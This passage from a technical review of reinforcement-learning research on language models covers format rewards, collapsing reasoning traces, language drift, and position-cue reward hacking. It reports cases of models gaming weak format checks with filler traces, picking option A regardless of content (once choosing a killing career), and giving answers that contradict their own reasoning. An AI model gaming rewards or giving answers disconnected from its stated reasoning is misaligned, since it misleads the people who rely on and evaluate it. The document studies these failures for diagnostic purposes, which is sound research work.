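Models trained on logic puzzles in *Logic-RL* (2025) showed most of these faults while the format rules were loose. They skipped the trace, reasoned inside the answer tags, or continued reasoning after the answer. Some filled the trace by restating the question or writing phrases such as "thinking process here". This filler passes a word-count check, so the parser should also compare the trace with the prompt.

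The same project recommends ending the prompt with the opening tag, which makes the format easier for a base model to follow. The response then lacks an opening tag, so a parser that reads only the response will classify every trace as malformed.

Common format rewards are often weaker than this parser. *SATQuest* (2025) prints the code for two, adapted from the open-source library Open-R1. One gives a quarter point for each of four tags that appears exactly once. The other searches for a think block followed by an answer block and sets the reward according to how much of the response the match covers. A response with nothing between the think tags and 105 between the answer tags gets the full reward from both. The tag count also ignores order, and the search can miss a duplicated think block. As printed, the search pattern allows at most one whitespace character between the blocks, so a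 response with a harmless blank line there would get no reward from the search.

All-or-nothing rules are stricter. *Jigsaw-R1* (2025) gives half a point only if every tag appears once, the tags are in order, and the program can extract the answer. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) gives 0.1 for correct format and scores the answer only if the format check passes. Under that rule, a correct answer without tags gets no reward, and the average reward can rise just because the model has learned to write the tags.

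### How the extractor changes the score

The same confusion can arise when measuring accuracy. A small open testbed compared three ways of extracting an answer from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct's responses to GSM8K problems. The model was prompted to work step by step and put its final answer in answer tags. The lenient extractor accepts a response if the correct number appears anywhere in it, the second takes the last number, and the strict one reads only the text inside the answer tags.

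Each extractor can fail on the pencil question. If the model works out 105, subtracts a discount that isn't in the question and answers 95, the lenient extractor counts the response as correct because 105 appears in it. If the model ends with "105 cents buys all 7", the last-number extractor takes 7 as the answer. If the model writes "105" without tags, the strict extractor finds no answer.

A judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, identified the real final answer in 500 responses. It had agreed with a human reader on 48 of 50 earlier ones, and both disagreements turned out to be the human's mistakes. By the judge's reading, 140 of the 500 responses were correct, or 28%. The extractors gave these results:

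| Extractor | Measured accuracy | Correct responses missed | Wrong responses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 38.4% | 5 | 57 |
| Last number | 26.6% | 12 | 5 |
| Strict tag | 9.2% | 96 | 2 |

Without any change to the model, its measured accuracy ranges from 9% to 38%.

The testbed then trained the model with GRPO on 100 problems, using a different reward in each run. In the table, format means the share of responses with correct answer tags, and accuracy is by last number:

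| Reward | Format before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Lenient answer only | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| 70% lenient answer, 30% format | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |
| Strict tag | 0.417 → 0.890 | 0.265 → 0.282 |

With the format-only reward, most of the drop in accuracy came in the first 20 steps. By then, accuracy had fallen to 0.060 and the format score had reached 0.967. A response got full reward for putting any number between the tags. Once nearly every response did this, rewards within a group no longer differed, so they gave no training signal. The reward also didn't depend on whether the number was correct, so it could not bring accuracy back. Putting most of the reward's weight on a correct answer prevented this.

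The strict-tag run is more misleading because its score looks like progress. Accuracy by strict tag rose from 10% to 27%, but accuracy by last number rose by less than two percentage points, so most of the apparent gain came from tag use. On 50 test problems with greedy decoding, the judge scored the model at 46% before training and 48% after, a difference of one problem.

The run rewarded by the last-number extractor scored only 32% on those 50 problems, although that extractor had been the most accurate of the three. With one seed and so few problems, this is weak evidence against using it as a reward. The large changes in format are more convincing than any ranking of the extractors.

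A trainer should score every checkpoint with at least one extractor that the reward doesn't use. If the strict score rises while the last-number score stays flat, the model has learned the format.

Imitation may teach the format with less training than reward does. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports that 40,000 steps of GRPO on GSM8K, with no imitation stage, produced badly formatted traces. The researchers then taught a model the basic structure with four passes over 50 examples written only to show the form.

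### Traces that shrink to almost nothing

A reasoning trace can have correct tags and still be trivial. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter cybersecurity model that first learned to reason by imitating about two million examples, then trained with GRPO on a reward for correct answers. Despite the imitation training, in an early version of the GRPO stage the model gave correct answers after empty or nonsensical traces and sometimes left out the tags. For example, it might write only "No" as its reasoning for every prompt.

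Yang and colleagues point out that the verifier checked only the answer, which explains why the reward allowed the collapse. They also write that the model prefers short outputs because the GRPO loss falls as outputs lengthen, but a model minimising such a loss would write more. Dividing by length does favour the shorter of two correct responses, however, so the loss could have helped to shorten the traces of a model that was usually right.

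In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained models to decide whether posts broke a policy. When the models were rewarded for matching the correct label, their reasoning shrank from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50, and they often gave a brief or empty explanation followed by "True" or "False".

A judge model also found fewer factual errors in the shorter traces, but Liu, Lu and colleagues attribute this largely to the smaller number of statements. If 4% of a model's statements are false, a trace with 20 independent statements has a 56% chance of containing at least one error, while a trace with three has a 12% chance. A factuality check on shrinking traces should therefore count errors per statement.

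A third collapse began with traces getting longer. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-8B to predict which of two research ideas would score higher on a benchmark. The reward was 3 points for a correct prediction and −3 for a wrong one, plus up to 1 point for format. After about 23,000 steps of DAPO, response length rose sharply and the reward dropped sharply. Length then fell to nine tokens, enough for the tags and the prediction, and stayed there while the reward returned to its earlier level.

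One possible explanation for this sequence is that very long responses hit the 3,600-token limit before giving an answer, so any short response that finished had a large advantage. Mule and colleagues don't test this. Whatever the cause, someone who looked only at the reward before and after would have seen a brief disturbance and a full recovery.

### Penalising trivial reasoning

Yang and colleagues responded with a format penalty. A program checks that the tags are present and that the text between them is neither very short nor repetitive, and it lowers the reward if either check fails. This catches an empty block, the word "No", and "No" written a hundred times, but it misses "I identify the given quantities, choose the right operation and verify the result", which is long enough and isn't repetitive.

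A minimum length is easier to satisfy without reasoning when it is the only check. Mule and colleagues penalised responses of fewer than 600 characters and raised the KL coefficient from 0.00001 to 0.0001. The model then repeated three or four sentences before its prediction. A repetition check would have blocked this, but perhaps not other kinds of padding.

The penalty also has to start early. If every response in a group already has "No" as its trace, they all incur the same penalty, so it has no effect on the update. A sensible threshold is a length that nearly all of the starting model's correct traces exceed. A higher one would reward the model for padding answers to easy questions.

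Starting from example traces worked better in the forecasting project. After imitating a small set of explanations, the model kept writing coherent traces during DAPO training. With Dr. GRPO, the traces still shrank, often to superficial claims. For instance, the model would justify choosing an idea by calling it "more recent", even when neither description contained a date. In the moderation project, imitation kept the reasoning well structured, but the model invented more facts to support its label than when reinforcement learning started from the base model.

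### When a missing trace is a failure

Some tasks may not need written reasoning. Mule and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B by imitation to give only the prediction. They counted a pair as correct only if the model chose the right idea in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The results below are percentages on their main test, on pairs from other fields, and on a test set built by a different team:

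| Training | Resulting trace | Main test | Other fields | Independent test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of answers only | None | 77.1 | 45.7 | 63.4 |
| DAPO alone | Missing or repetitive | 72.7 | 46.0 | 65.9 |
| Example traces, then DAPO | Coherent | 71.4 | 48.4 | 61.8 |
| Example traces, then Dr. GRPO | Superficial | 71.4 | 49.1 | 67.5 |

The model with coherent traces doesn't have the top score in any column. This gives no sign that a better trace leads to a better prediction, though it doesn't prove that reasoning is useless for forecasting, because the training methods differ in more than their traces. For accuracy alone, training the model to answer directly is simpler. But Mule and colleagues also wanted explanations that a researcher could read, and the nine-token model didn't provide them, regardless of its accuracy.

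Models usually become less accurate at mathematics when they stop writing out their reasoning. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes GRPO training on one badly chosen example that rewarded answers without reasoning. Average response length fell from 511 tokens to 46 in 58 steps. Accuracy dropped from 65% to 48% on MATH-500 and from 40% to 25% on AMC problems. Most of the shortening happened in the first 20 steps, before accuracy declined, so a sudden drop in length can serve as an early warning.

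A model may still be able to reason after it stops doing so. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) studies models that learned to reason and then went through further training, in one case on answers alone. When not forced to reason, the models no longer opened a reasoning block, and each solved about a third of the problems or fewer. Models that had seen the same solutions many times were especially fragile. After further training on instructions, one of these models scored 59.3% even when forced to reason, but a single update on correct solutions raised its score to 84.7%. A control designed to rule out new learning of mathematics closed the gap just as well after 20 updates. The researchers therefore dropped their claim that the model had lost more than the habit of reasoning.

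These results suggest a test for a model whose reasoning traces have disappeared. The trainer runs the starting checkpoint and the final model on the same questions twice, once asking for a direct answer and once starting the response for the model with an opening tag and a few words of reasoning.

- If the starting checkpoint is as accurate without a trace, the task probably never needed one.
- If the final model improves when forced to reason, it has lost a useful habit, and a short round of training on good traces may restore it.
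- If forcing doesn't help, but the final model answers directly as well as the starting checkpoint did with a trace, it has learned to do without one.
- If it does worse than that either way, training has damaged the model.

The empty traces may also come from the data used before reinforcement learning. Many fine-tuning sets contain answers without reasoning, and some training code inserts an empty think block where the reasoning would go. The ordinary loss then teaches the model to write that block. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) tests a remedy that keeps the block in the text but leaves it out of the loss, so the model learns only the answer. Running the parser on the starting checkpoint would show whether this is the source.

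### What the language drift theorems prove

A trace can pass the parser and still be hard to read. Language drift is the movement of a trace's wording away from ordinary human language during training. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define it for a model π as

$$\text{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Bigl[D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

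For each question *x*, the formula compares the traces and answers people would write with those the model would write, then averages over questions. The KL divergence is large when the model gives very low probability to something people write.

Drift is an imperfect measure of readability because it can be high even when every trace is clear. Suppose people phrase a step in one of two equally clear ways, half the time each. A model that uses the first phrasing 99% of the time has a drift of about 1.6. If it uses the second only once in a million times, the drift is about 6.2, and it keeps growing as the second phrasing becomes rarer.

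Sullivan and Koller prove three results:

- Outcome-only reward permits unlimited drift. The reward can keep rising while the trace moves as far as one likes from human language, because the reward depends only on the answer.
- Imitation doesn't. If the model's fit to a fixed set of examples never gets worse, its drift stays below a finite bound.
- Limiting drift limits reward. For any cap on drift, some higher cap allows a higher expected reward.

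Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that allowing a model to drift does not cause it to drift. The first theorem covers every possible sequence of models whose reward never falls, including ones that no real training run would produce. Reinforcement learning often stays close to the starting model. The bound for imitation may also be very large, so a particular imitation run could drift further than a particular reinforcement learning run.

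The third theorem matters less in practice than it seems to, because changes in the answer alone can make drift infinite. A model that earns the maximum reward never gives a wrong answer, but people sometimes do, so the model assigns zero probability to something people write. Its drift is then infinite even if its traces are ordinary English.

If the model doesn't have to be perfect, the required drift can be small. Suppose people answer the pencil question wrongly 10% of the time. A model could copy human traces exactly but use one that leads to a wrong answer only once in a billion responses. Its drift would be about 1.7, and every trace would be one that a person might have written.

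Sullivan and Koller reply that the problem is worse on tasks people usually get wrong. They argue that if the model keeps writing human traces on these tasks, it must attach correct answers to incorrect reasoning, so the words no longer mean what they did. But their proofs assume that people write every possible trace with some probability, and a model could learn to favour the rare correct ones. The drift would be larger than in the pencil example, but the traces would still be readable.

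They also cite DeepSeek-R1, where a reward for sticking to one language made traces easier to read but reduced performance. This is evidence about only one constraint, and the theorem doesn't establish how large the loss must be.

### Testing whether other models can follow the trace

Since nobody can compute the human distribution, Sullivan and Koller measured how well other models could follow a trace. They trained three base models on GSM8K, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, by imitation of written solutions and by DAPO with a reward for the final answer. Each combination had five random seeds. The test then ran as follows:

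1. The trained model writes a trace and an answer for each validation question.
2. The researchers cut the trace at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length.
3. Three small instruction-tuned models read each partial trace, without the question, and guess the final answer.
4. A guess counts if it matches the answer that the trained model submitted, whether or not that answer is correct.
5. The researchers plot the match rate against the share of the trace shown, and measure the area between the curves for reinforcement learning and imitation.

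Leaving out the question stops the readers from solving the problem themselves. Scoring agreement instead of correctness lets a clear trace count as clear even when it leads to a wrong answer.

More accurate models might be easier to follow simply because they reason better. To control for this, the researchers repeated the comparison with checkpoints of similar accuracy. For Llama and Gemma, they took an earlier, weaker imitation checkpoint, and for Qwen an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint. In the last two columns below, a negative number means that the readers followed the reinforcement learning traces less well:

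| Model | Accuracy, reinforcement learning | Accuracy, imitation | Difference, best checkpoints | Difference, matched accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.01 |

The gap for Llama and Gemma survives the control, so lower accuracy doesn't explain it.

Sullivan and Koller attribute the difference between models to how new the task was to each. On this account, drift is a by-product of discovering new behaviour. Base models often answer correctly and then invent further questions, but the scoring counts only the last answer. Before training, Qwen's last answer was right in 20% of cases, and in another 41% only its first answer was right. Learning to stop could therefore account for about two thirds of its improvement. Llama's first or last answer was right in only 8% of cases and Gemma's in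 only 3%, so these models had more to learn.

The explanation is plausible, but three models are too few to establish it. Qwen differs from the other two in pretraining data and final accuracy as well as in how familiar the task was. Gemma drifted less than Llama, even though the task was newest to Gemma. The researchers suggest that Gemma succeeded too rarely to receive much training signal. That may be right, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test.

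The test also measures more than readability. Readers can guess the answer more easily from a trace that states its total early than from one that gives it only in the last line, even if both are clear. The imitation models had learned from human-written GSM8K solutions, whose style the readers probably knew. The published examples are more often odd than unreadable. In one, a Llama model calls a $100 grooming fee "the cost of the dog", subtracts the 30% discount and correctly answers 70. A person can follow this reasoning even though it mislabels the fee.

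In a second version of the test, the readers were the other four runs of the same model trained by the same method. Llama and Gemma runs trained by reinforcement learning followed each other's traces less well than imitation-trained runs did, which suggests that each had drifted in its own direction. The result was the reverse for Qwen. A trainer should therefore keep the same outside readers throughout a run, and not assume that another run of the same model will understand the traces better. A later section covers whether the model itself uses a trace that others can read.

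### Drift that comes with falling accuracy

In the run described earlier, Dang and Ngo's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model began writing unreadable and non-English text. They tried twice more to prevent this. They first mixed in easier problems and lowered the token limit to 3,584. Accuracy on AMC23 rose from 63% to 80% within 100 steps, but after 150 to 200 steps it declined and mixed-language text returned. They then added a length-dependent reward and an instruction to reply only in English. Response length became steadier, but mixed-language text was still present after 200 steps.

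Dang and Ngo blame the multilingual base model and token limits that were too tight for the hardest problems. Novelty doesn't explain this case well, since the model could already solve most of the AMC23 problems before training. Accuracy fell at about the same time as the language changed, so plotting accuracy during training would have revealed the problem. Dang and Ngo avoided the problem by keeping checkpoints from steps 50 and 100, but they didn't solve it.

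Yang and colleagues saw something similar when they trained their security model on a mixture of tasks. On tasks where it was weak, the model wrote very long responses full of gibberish and repeated words. Averaging the loss over all tokens in the batch gave these responses more influence and often led to collapse, while GRPO's original averaging and Dr. GRPO's constant divisor were both stable. This is a reason to divide by a constant rather than by the batch's token count when tasks differ widely in difficulty, at least without DAPO's penalty on overlong responses.

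A simple way to detect language changes is to measure the share of letters outside the expected alphabet, ignoring mathematical symbols. This finds Chinese or Russian in an English trace but not German or Spanish, which need a language classifier. Neither method would flag garbled English such as "unit unit fifteen". To catch that, the trainer needs people or models to read the traces and answer a fixed set of questions about them.

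### Gibberish on a single training question

An extreme experiment shows that the choice of questions matters. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on one algebra problem about wind pressure on a sail, sampling 1,024 responses to it at every step. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 36% to about 74%, nearly the same as after training on 1,209 problems.

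Part of that gain came from better formatting. At the start, the model sometimes repeated a stray word and never gave an answer. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) attributes most of the reported gains from single-example training to format correction. Wang, Yang and colleagues agree that this may be true of some examples, but they found further improvement with others, including the sail problem. In a related run, they marked an absurd answer to that problem, 929725, as correct, and the model could hardly ever match it. MATH-500 accuracy still reached 64.4%, helped by a term in the loss that encourages varied output, so most of the improvement didn't require learning from correct answers.

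Before step 100, the model was already solving the training problem almost every time, and its test scores kept improving long after that. By step 1,860, its trace for the sail problem had become a long string of unrelated words in several languages, mixed with pieces of the correct calculation. But at the same checkpoint, it scored 74% on MATH-500, and its traces for the test problems were still readable.

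The loss may explain why the gibberish stayed confined to the training problem. Once all eight responses in a group are correct, the only active terms are a weak KL penalty and a term that encourages varied output. The latter could push the wording on this one problem toward randomness for hundreds of steps. Whenever the randomness made an answer wrong, the reward would correct it, preserving the calculation and little else. Wang, Yang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they found that entropy, a measure of randomness in the model's choices, rose sharply after about 1,300 steps.

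The gibberish appeared in training samples but not in test samples, so a trainer who read only one kind would have either thought the model was ruined or missed the problem. The fixed set for reading should therefore include both kinds, with some training questions that the model has long been answering correctly.

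## Testing whether the model follows a surface cue

A trace can be readable and correct while the answer beside it follows a surface cue. Reading more responses to the training questions won't reveal this, because there the cue and the right answer agree. The trainer has to separate them:

1. List the possible surface cues in the training data, such as option position, a phrase in the question or, as with questions selected for their long correct responses, length. For each one, work out the score of a rule that uses nothing else.
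2. Build a held-out set in which the feature no longer predicts the answer, for instance by shuffling the options.
3. On that set, record both the accuracy and how often the answer agrees with the cue.
4. Train a second model in the same way on data where the link never held, and compare the two.

The trainer needs the second model because many models favour certain options before any reward training. If the trained model picks A on 40% of shuffled questions, the trainer has to compare the two models to know whether the reward caused that preference.

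### The option-A experiment

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar ran this test on ten Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4.1-mini wrote three wrong options for each GSM8K problem, based on common procedural mistakes. The researchers made two training sets with the same options, one with every correct option at A and one with the options shuffled. They used GRPO with three random seeds and trained only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of parameters added to the model. The reward depended only on the chosen letter and the format, not on the content of the trace. They then tested both versions of each model on 135 new questions with shuffled options.

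| Model | Training data | Accuracy | Chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Shuffled | 67% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Always A | 26% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Shuffled | 82% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Always A | 31% | 94% |

If A is the correct answer to a quarter of the shuffled questions, a model that picks A 94% of the time can score at most 25% + 6% = 31%. Llama-3.1-8B reached that maximum, so it was probably almost always right on the few questions where it chose another letter, and we can learn very little about its arithmetic from its low score.

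The habit grew during training, at a speed that varied between models and seeds, so it wasn't just a preference that the models already had. The larger Qwen2.5 models kept their accuracy high and chose A at low rates after the same always-A training. Size alone doesn't explain this, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that ordinary position bias shrinks as models grow, so larger models may start with less of the habit for the reward to strengthen. They may also have less to gain from it. If a model solves 95% of the questions, about two thirds of its groups of eight responses are entirely correct and carry no signal about correctness, compared with only a fifth at 82%.

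### Right arithmetic, wrong letter

Many of the wrong answers showed reasoning-answer decoupling, in which the trace reaches the correct result but the model submits a different answer. In one test question, Juice Box A costs 4 dollars, Box B costs 5 dollars more than A, and Box C costs 7 dollars more than A. The question asks how much more C costs than B. After always-A training, Qwen2.5-3B correctly wrote that B costs 9 dollars, C costs 11 and the difference is 2. The options were A = 3, B = 4, C = 1 and D = 2, and the model chose option A.

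The researchers measured decoupling in two ways. Number matching takes the last number in the trace and counts a case if it equals the correct answer while the chosen option is wrong. In the other method, a GPT-4.1-mini judge compares the trace with a verified solution and decides whether the reasoning supports the right answer. The figures below are percentages of all test questions, with number matching first and the judge second:

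| Model | Shuffled training | Always-A training | Always-A, then 200 shuffled steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.5 / 21.7 | 4.9 / 17.3 | 0.7 / 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2 / 11.4 | 28.6 / 42.7 | 17.8 / 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0 / 5.7 | 19.3 / 65.9 | 0.0 / 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2 / 4.0 | 4.4 / 10.1 | 0.0 / 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2 / 2.5 | 1.7 / 5.4 | 0.0 / 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5 / 2.2 | 15.6 / 29.1 | 1.2 / 11.1 |

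The two methods support different conclusions about Qwen2.5-3B. A model that always picks A is wrong on about 75% of the questions. The judge's figure of 66% would mean that the model reasoned correctly on nearly nine in ten of those questions and kept almost all of its arithmetic ability, whereas the 19% from number matching would mean that it reasoned correctly on only a quarter of them and lost most of that ability.

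Number matching probably misses many cases. A trace that ends "so Box C costs 2 dollars more than the 9-dollar box" fails the check because its last number is 9. The 3-billion-parameter model also scores lower on this measure than the 1.5-billion one, although the larger model should have kept more of its arithmetic. But the judge may count too many cases. It found decoupling in 31% of responses from Gemma-3-1B after shuffled training, while number matching found it in 6%. Settling this would require reading a sample of the traces on which the two methods disagree.

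The reported spread across seeds isn't useful here, because the paper's table lists a standard deviation of 0.020 for the 3-billion-parameter model even where its mean rate is zero. Rates can't be negative, so a mean of zero requires a rate of zero for every seed and therefore a standard deviation of zero.

A low decoupling rate is also ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B has a low rate because it mostly chooses the right option, while Qwen2.5-0.5B probably has one because it rarely reaches the right number. The rate is informative only alongside accuracy and the share of A answers.

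### Transfer and recovery

After always-A training, the models also favored A outside mathematics. On 50 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 72% to 80% of the time, depending on the seed, compared with 24% to 32% after shuffled training. The gap of about 50 points is large relative to the sampling error of about six points per run, even with so few questions. For one seed of Qwen2.5-3B, the share of A answers rose from 34% to 82%.

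The researchers also tested whether the model was following position or content. They asked it to choose between a career of killing people for money and one of honest work, 50 times in each order. After always-A training, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing in 84% of samples when it was option A and in none when it was option B. A model that preferred the content would have chosen killing in both orders. The original model and the one with shuffled training chose it at most 4% of the time in either order. However, the test uses a single prompt, and the effect was much weaker in Qwen2.5-3B (26%) and close to zero in most larger models.

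Then they continued training the always-A models for 200 GRPO steps on shuffled questions. Some recovered, including Qwen2.5-3B on the mathematics questions, but others recovered only partly. Two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B seeds still chose A on about 84% of the MMLU questions, no less than before this training, and the model still chose killing 70% of the time when that answer was at A.

GRPO may slow recovery. When a model picks A 99% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight contain only A, so the model can't learn from them to choose differently. First training it to imitate a few correct answers at B, C and D might restore some variety. Slow learning doesn't explain why the habit persisted on MMLU after it had weakened in mathematics, so a trainer should repeat the test on an unrelated subject before considering a model fixed.

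### What the controls rule out

The shuffled runs used the same questions, reward, adapters and training stages, so none of these caused the collapse by itself. But the training stages could have made the cue easier to learn. Models gave only a letter in the first stage, the letter and then the reasoning in the second, and the reasoning before the letter in the third.

In the first two stages, the model chooses a letter before writing any working. With always-A data, it can learn to write A without consulting a trace and keep doing so in the third stage. By then, nearly every response may earn full reward for correctness, so training puts little pressure on the model either to use its trace or to stop reasoning correctly. The sound arithmetic in the decoupled responses may mostly reflect abilities the model had before training. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* adds some support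 for this explanation, since asking for step-by-step reasoning significantly reduced position bias in almost all the models tested.

The decoupling may therefore depend partly on the order of the stages. A run with shuffled data in the first two stages and always-A data only in the third would test this. If the model still learned to pick A after writing correct working, the reward alone would be enough to separate the answer from the working.

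The controls also test only for the surface cue that the researchers knew about. Both training sets and the test set contain wrong options written by GPT-4.1-mini. If those options often differ visibly from correct answers, for example by being rounder numbers, a model could use that difference to do well even on the shuffled test. A simple check is to show a model the four options without the question. Accuracy well above 25% would reveal another cue.

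The cue in this experiment always points to the correct answer, which real cues seldom do. If A were correct 60% of the time, a model that can solve 67% of the problems would earn less reward by always picking A than by solving them. The experiment doesn't show how reliable a cue must be before the model learns to follow it.

### Why outcome reward permits the cue

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, state the problem as a condition on the training data:

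$$R \perp C \mid S$$

Here *R* is the reward, *S* the surface cue and *C* the reasoning that the task requires. The condition holds when the reasoning doesn't help predict the reward once the cue is known. They prove that outcome training then favours a model that relies on the cue, if the cue is much easier to learn than the reasoning. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the cue predicts the reward there too.

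Always-A data meets the theorem's condition, and few rules are easier to learn than "pick A", yet the larger Qwen2.5 models mostly didn't adopt that rule. The theorem probably fails to predict this because it measures difficulty from a randomly initialized model, and a pretrained model that can already solve the problems doesn't need to learn the harder solution. The proof also assumes that training favors the easier of two equally rewarding solutions, which is the assumption that most needs evidence.

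The researchers' experiment changes a rule instead of an option's position. They took 472 problems from MATH and had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite them with altered rules, such as addition before multiplication. Under that rule, 2 + 3 × 4 is 20, not 14. Accuracy for models trained on outcomes fell as follows:

| Model | Usual rules | Altered rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.0% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.2% | 43.6% |
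| Llama-3-8B | 46.4% | 22.0% |

The traces often restated the new rule correctly and then calculated with the old one, so checking only whether the model had understood the instructions would have missed the fault. Models trained with rewards on individual steps lost only 8 to 11 points. However, the comparison doesn't include the models before either kind of training. Using the old rule is a habit from pretraining, so without that baseline the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop outcome reward caused.

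### Ignoring the image

A model's answer can also disagree with its trace when nobody plants a cue. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on multiple-choice questions about images and videos, and used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each answer agreed with its trace. Agreement fell from 85.2% after imitation to 81.3% after GRPO on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, and from 82.3% to 79.7% on MMVU, a video test. Human experts also found declines, but in samples of 50 the difference was three responses on one test and two on the other.

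They also shuffled the options, gave the model its original trace again and checked whether it chose the same answer. On MMVU it did so 31.4% of the time after imitation and 49.8% after GRPO, so this measure improved while agreement got worse. However, imitation-trained traces often end by naming a letter, which belongs to a different option after the shuffle, so a model that follows such a trace exactly fails the test. Removing the letter from the trace before shuffling would fix this.

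*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) tracked a model during outcome-only training on images. The share of questions that the model answered correctly with consistent reasoning peaked at about 51.2% between steps 20 and 30, then fell to 47.4% by step 140, a decline that final-answer accuracy alone would not have shown.

For a model that reads images, the text of the question can be the surface cue. To test this, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems for 100 GRPO steps, once with the real diagrams and once with a plain gray rectangle in place of each. They then tested both versions on problems with real diagrams. Accuracy started at 17.5% and rose by 23.8 percentage points after training on the diagrams, compared with 12.5 points after training on gray rectangles. With a 7-billion-parameter model, training on gray rectangles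 produced 78% of the gain from training on real diagrams.

About half of the smaller model's improvement, and more of the larger one's, required no visual learning. Better answer formatting doesn't explain this, because the proportion was similar on the 497 questions where the original model had already given a readable answer. The models still needed the diagrams at test time, since neither version improved by more than four points without them.

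To measure visual skill directly, Ye and colleagues paired images that have the same question but different answers. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so one that ignores the image scores zero. They trained the 3-billion-parameter model on real diagrams in two runs of 400 steps, training the image component as well. Geometry accuracy rose to 43.6% and 45.3%, but accuracy on pairs about the coordinates of a named point fell from 45.5% to 40.7% and 41.3%. This loss is not inevitable, since the 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on these pairs, though in a shorter run that kept the image component fixed.

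Another experiment used training data in which the text alone was useless. One question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point in a plot, which is at (−1, −1) in one image and (6, −1) in the paired image. On new and more crowded plots, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 42.5% to 74% after 30 steps and 87.5% after 100. At 30 steps, versions trained on gray rectangles had gained almost nothing with any of four seeds. Adding a caption that gave away the answer to the training question cut the gain by nearly two thirds. The training reward had passed 0.97 by step 13, long before the model stopped improving at the task, so the reward curve couldn't have shown which of these models was learning to use the image.

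Several studies suggest that models rely less on the image as their reasoning gets longer. *Look Again, Think Slowly* (2025) found that attention to the image, the weight the model gives it when choosing a token, falls to 20–30% of its initial level after roughly 300 tokens. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) also found less attention to the image and more to the instructions in longer traces. Some decline is expected, since attention weights sum to one and each new text token takes a share, and low attention doesn't prove that the model has stopped using what it saw earlier. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) proposes testing this more directly by showing the model the image again at intervals during its reasoning. If accuracy rises, the model had been losing visual information.

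There is also contrary evidence. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026), reinforcement learning slightly increased a measure of attention to the image, from 0.340 to 0.358, while the figure for text fell from 2.70 to 2.66. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO on questions that models can't answer well without the image, and accuracy rose on all four phrasings of the questions. Together with the plots of Ye and colleagues, these results suggest that the choice of questions matters more than reinforcement learning itself.

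### When the stated reasons decay

In the option-A experiment the traces stayed sound while the answers went wrong, but a model can also give right answers with unsound traces. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, trained judge models with GRPO to list their reasons and then pick the better of two responses. The reward was 1 if the choice matched a human's and 0 otherwise. The judges were Qwen3 models with 14 and 30 billion parameters, so smaller ones might behave differently.

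The researchers measured how many of the human's reasons each judge recovered, counting each of the judge's reasons only once. In one example, a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The human expert gave four reasons, including that response A broke the limit and never named the product. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the same winner as the expert, but its explanation cited the winner's emoji and its heading "Under 100 Characters" as strengths, without a character count. It recovered none of the four reasons, while the larger o3 recovered three.

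Outcome-only training made judges answer more like o3-mini. The share of human reasons they recovered fell from 25.1% to 21.1%, and on creative writing from 23.9% to 16.8%. They replaced specific evidence with remarks such as that one response was "more detailed". The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%, according to labels from DeepSeek-R1. The outcome reward was nearly the same as for a judge that was also rewarded for its reasons.

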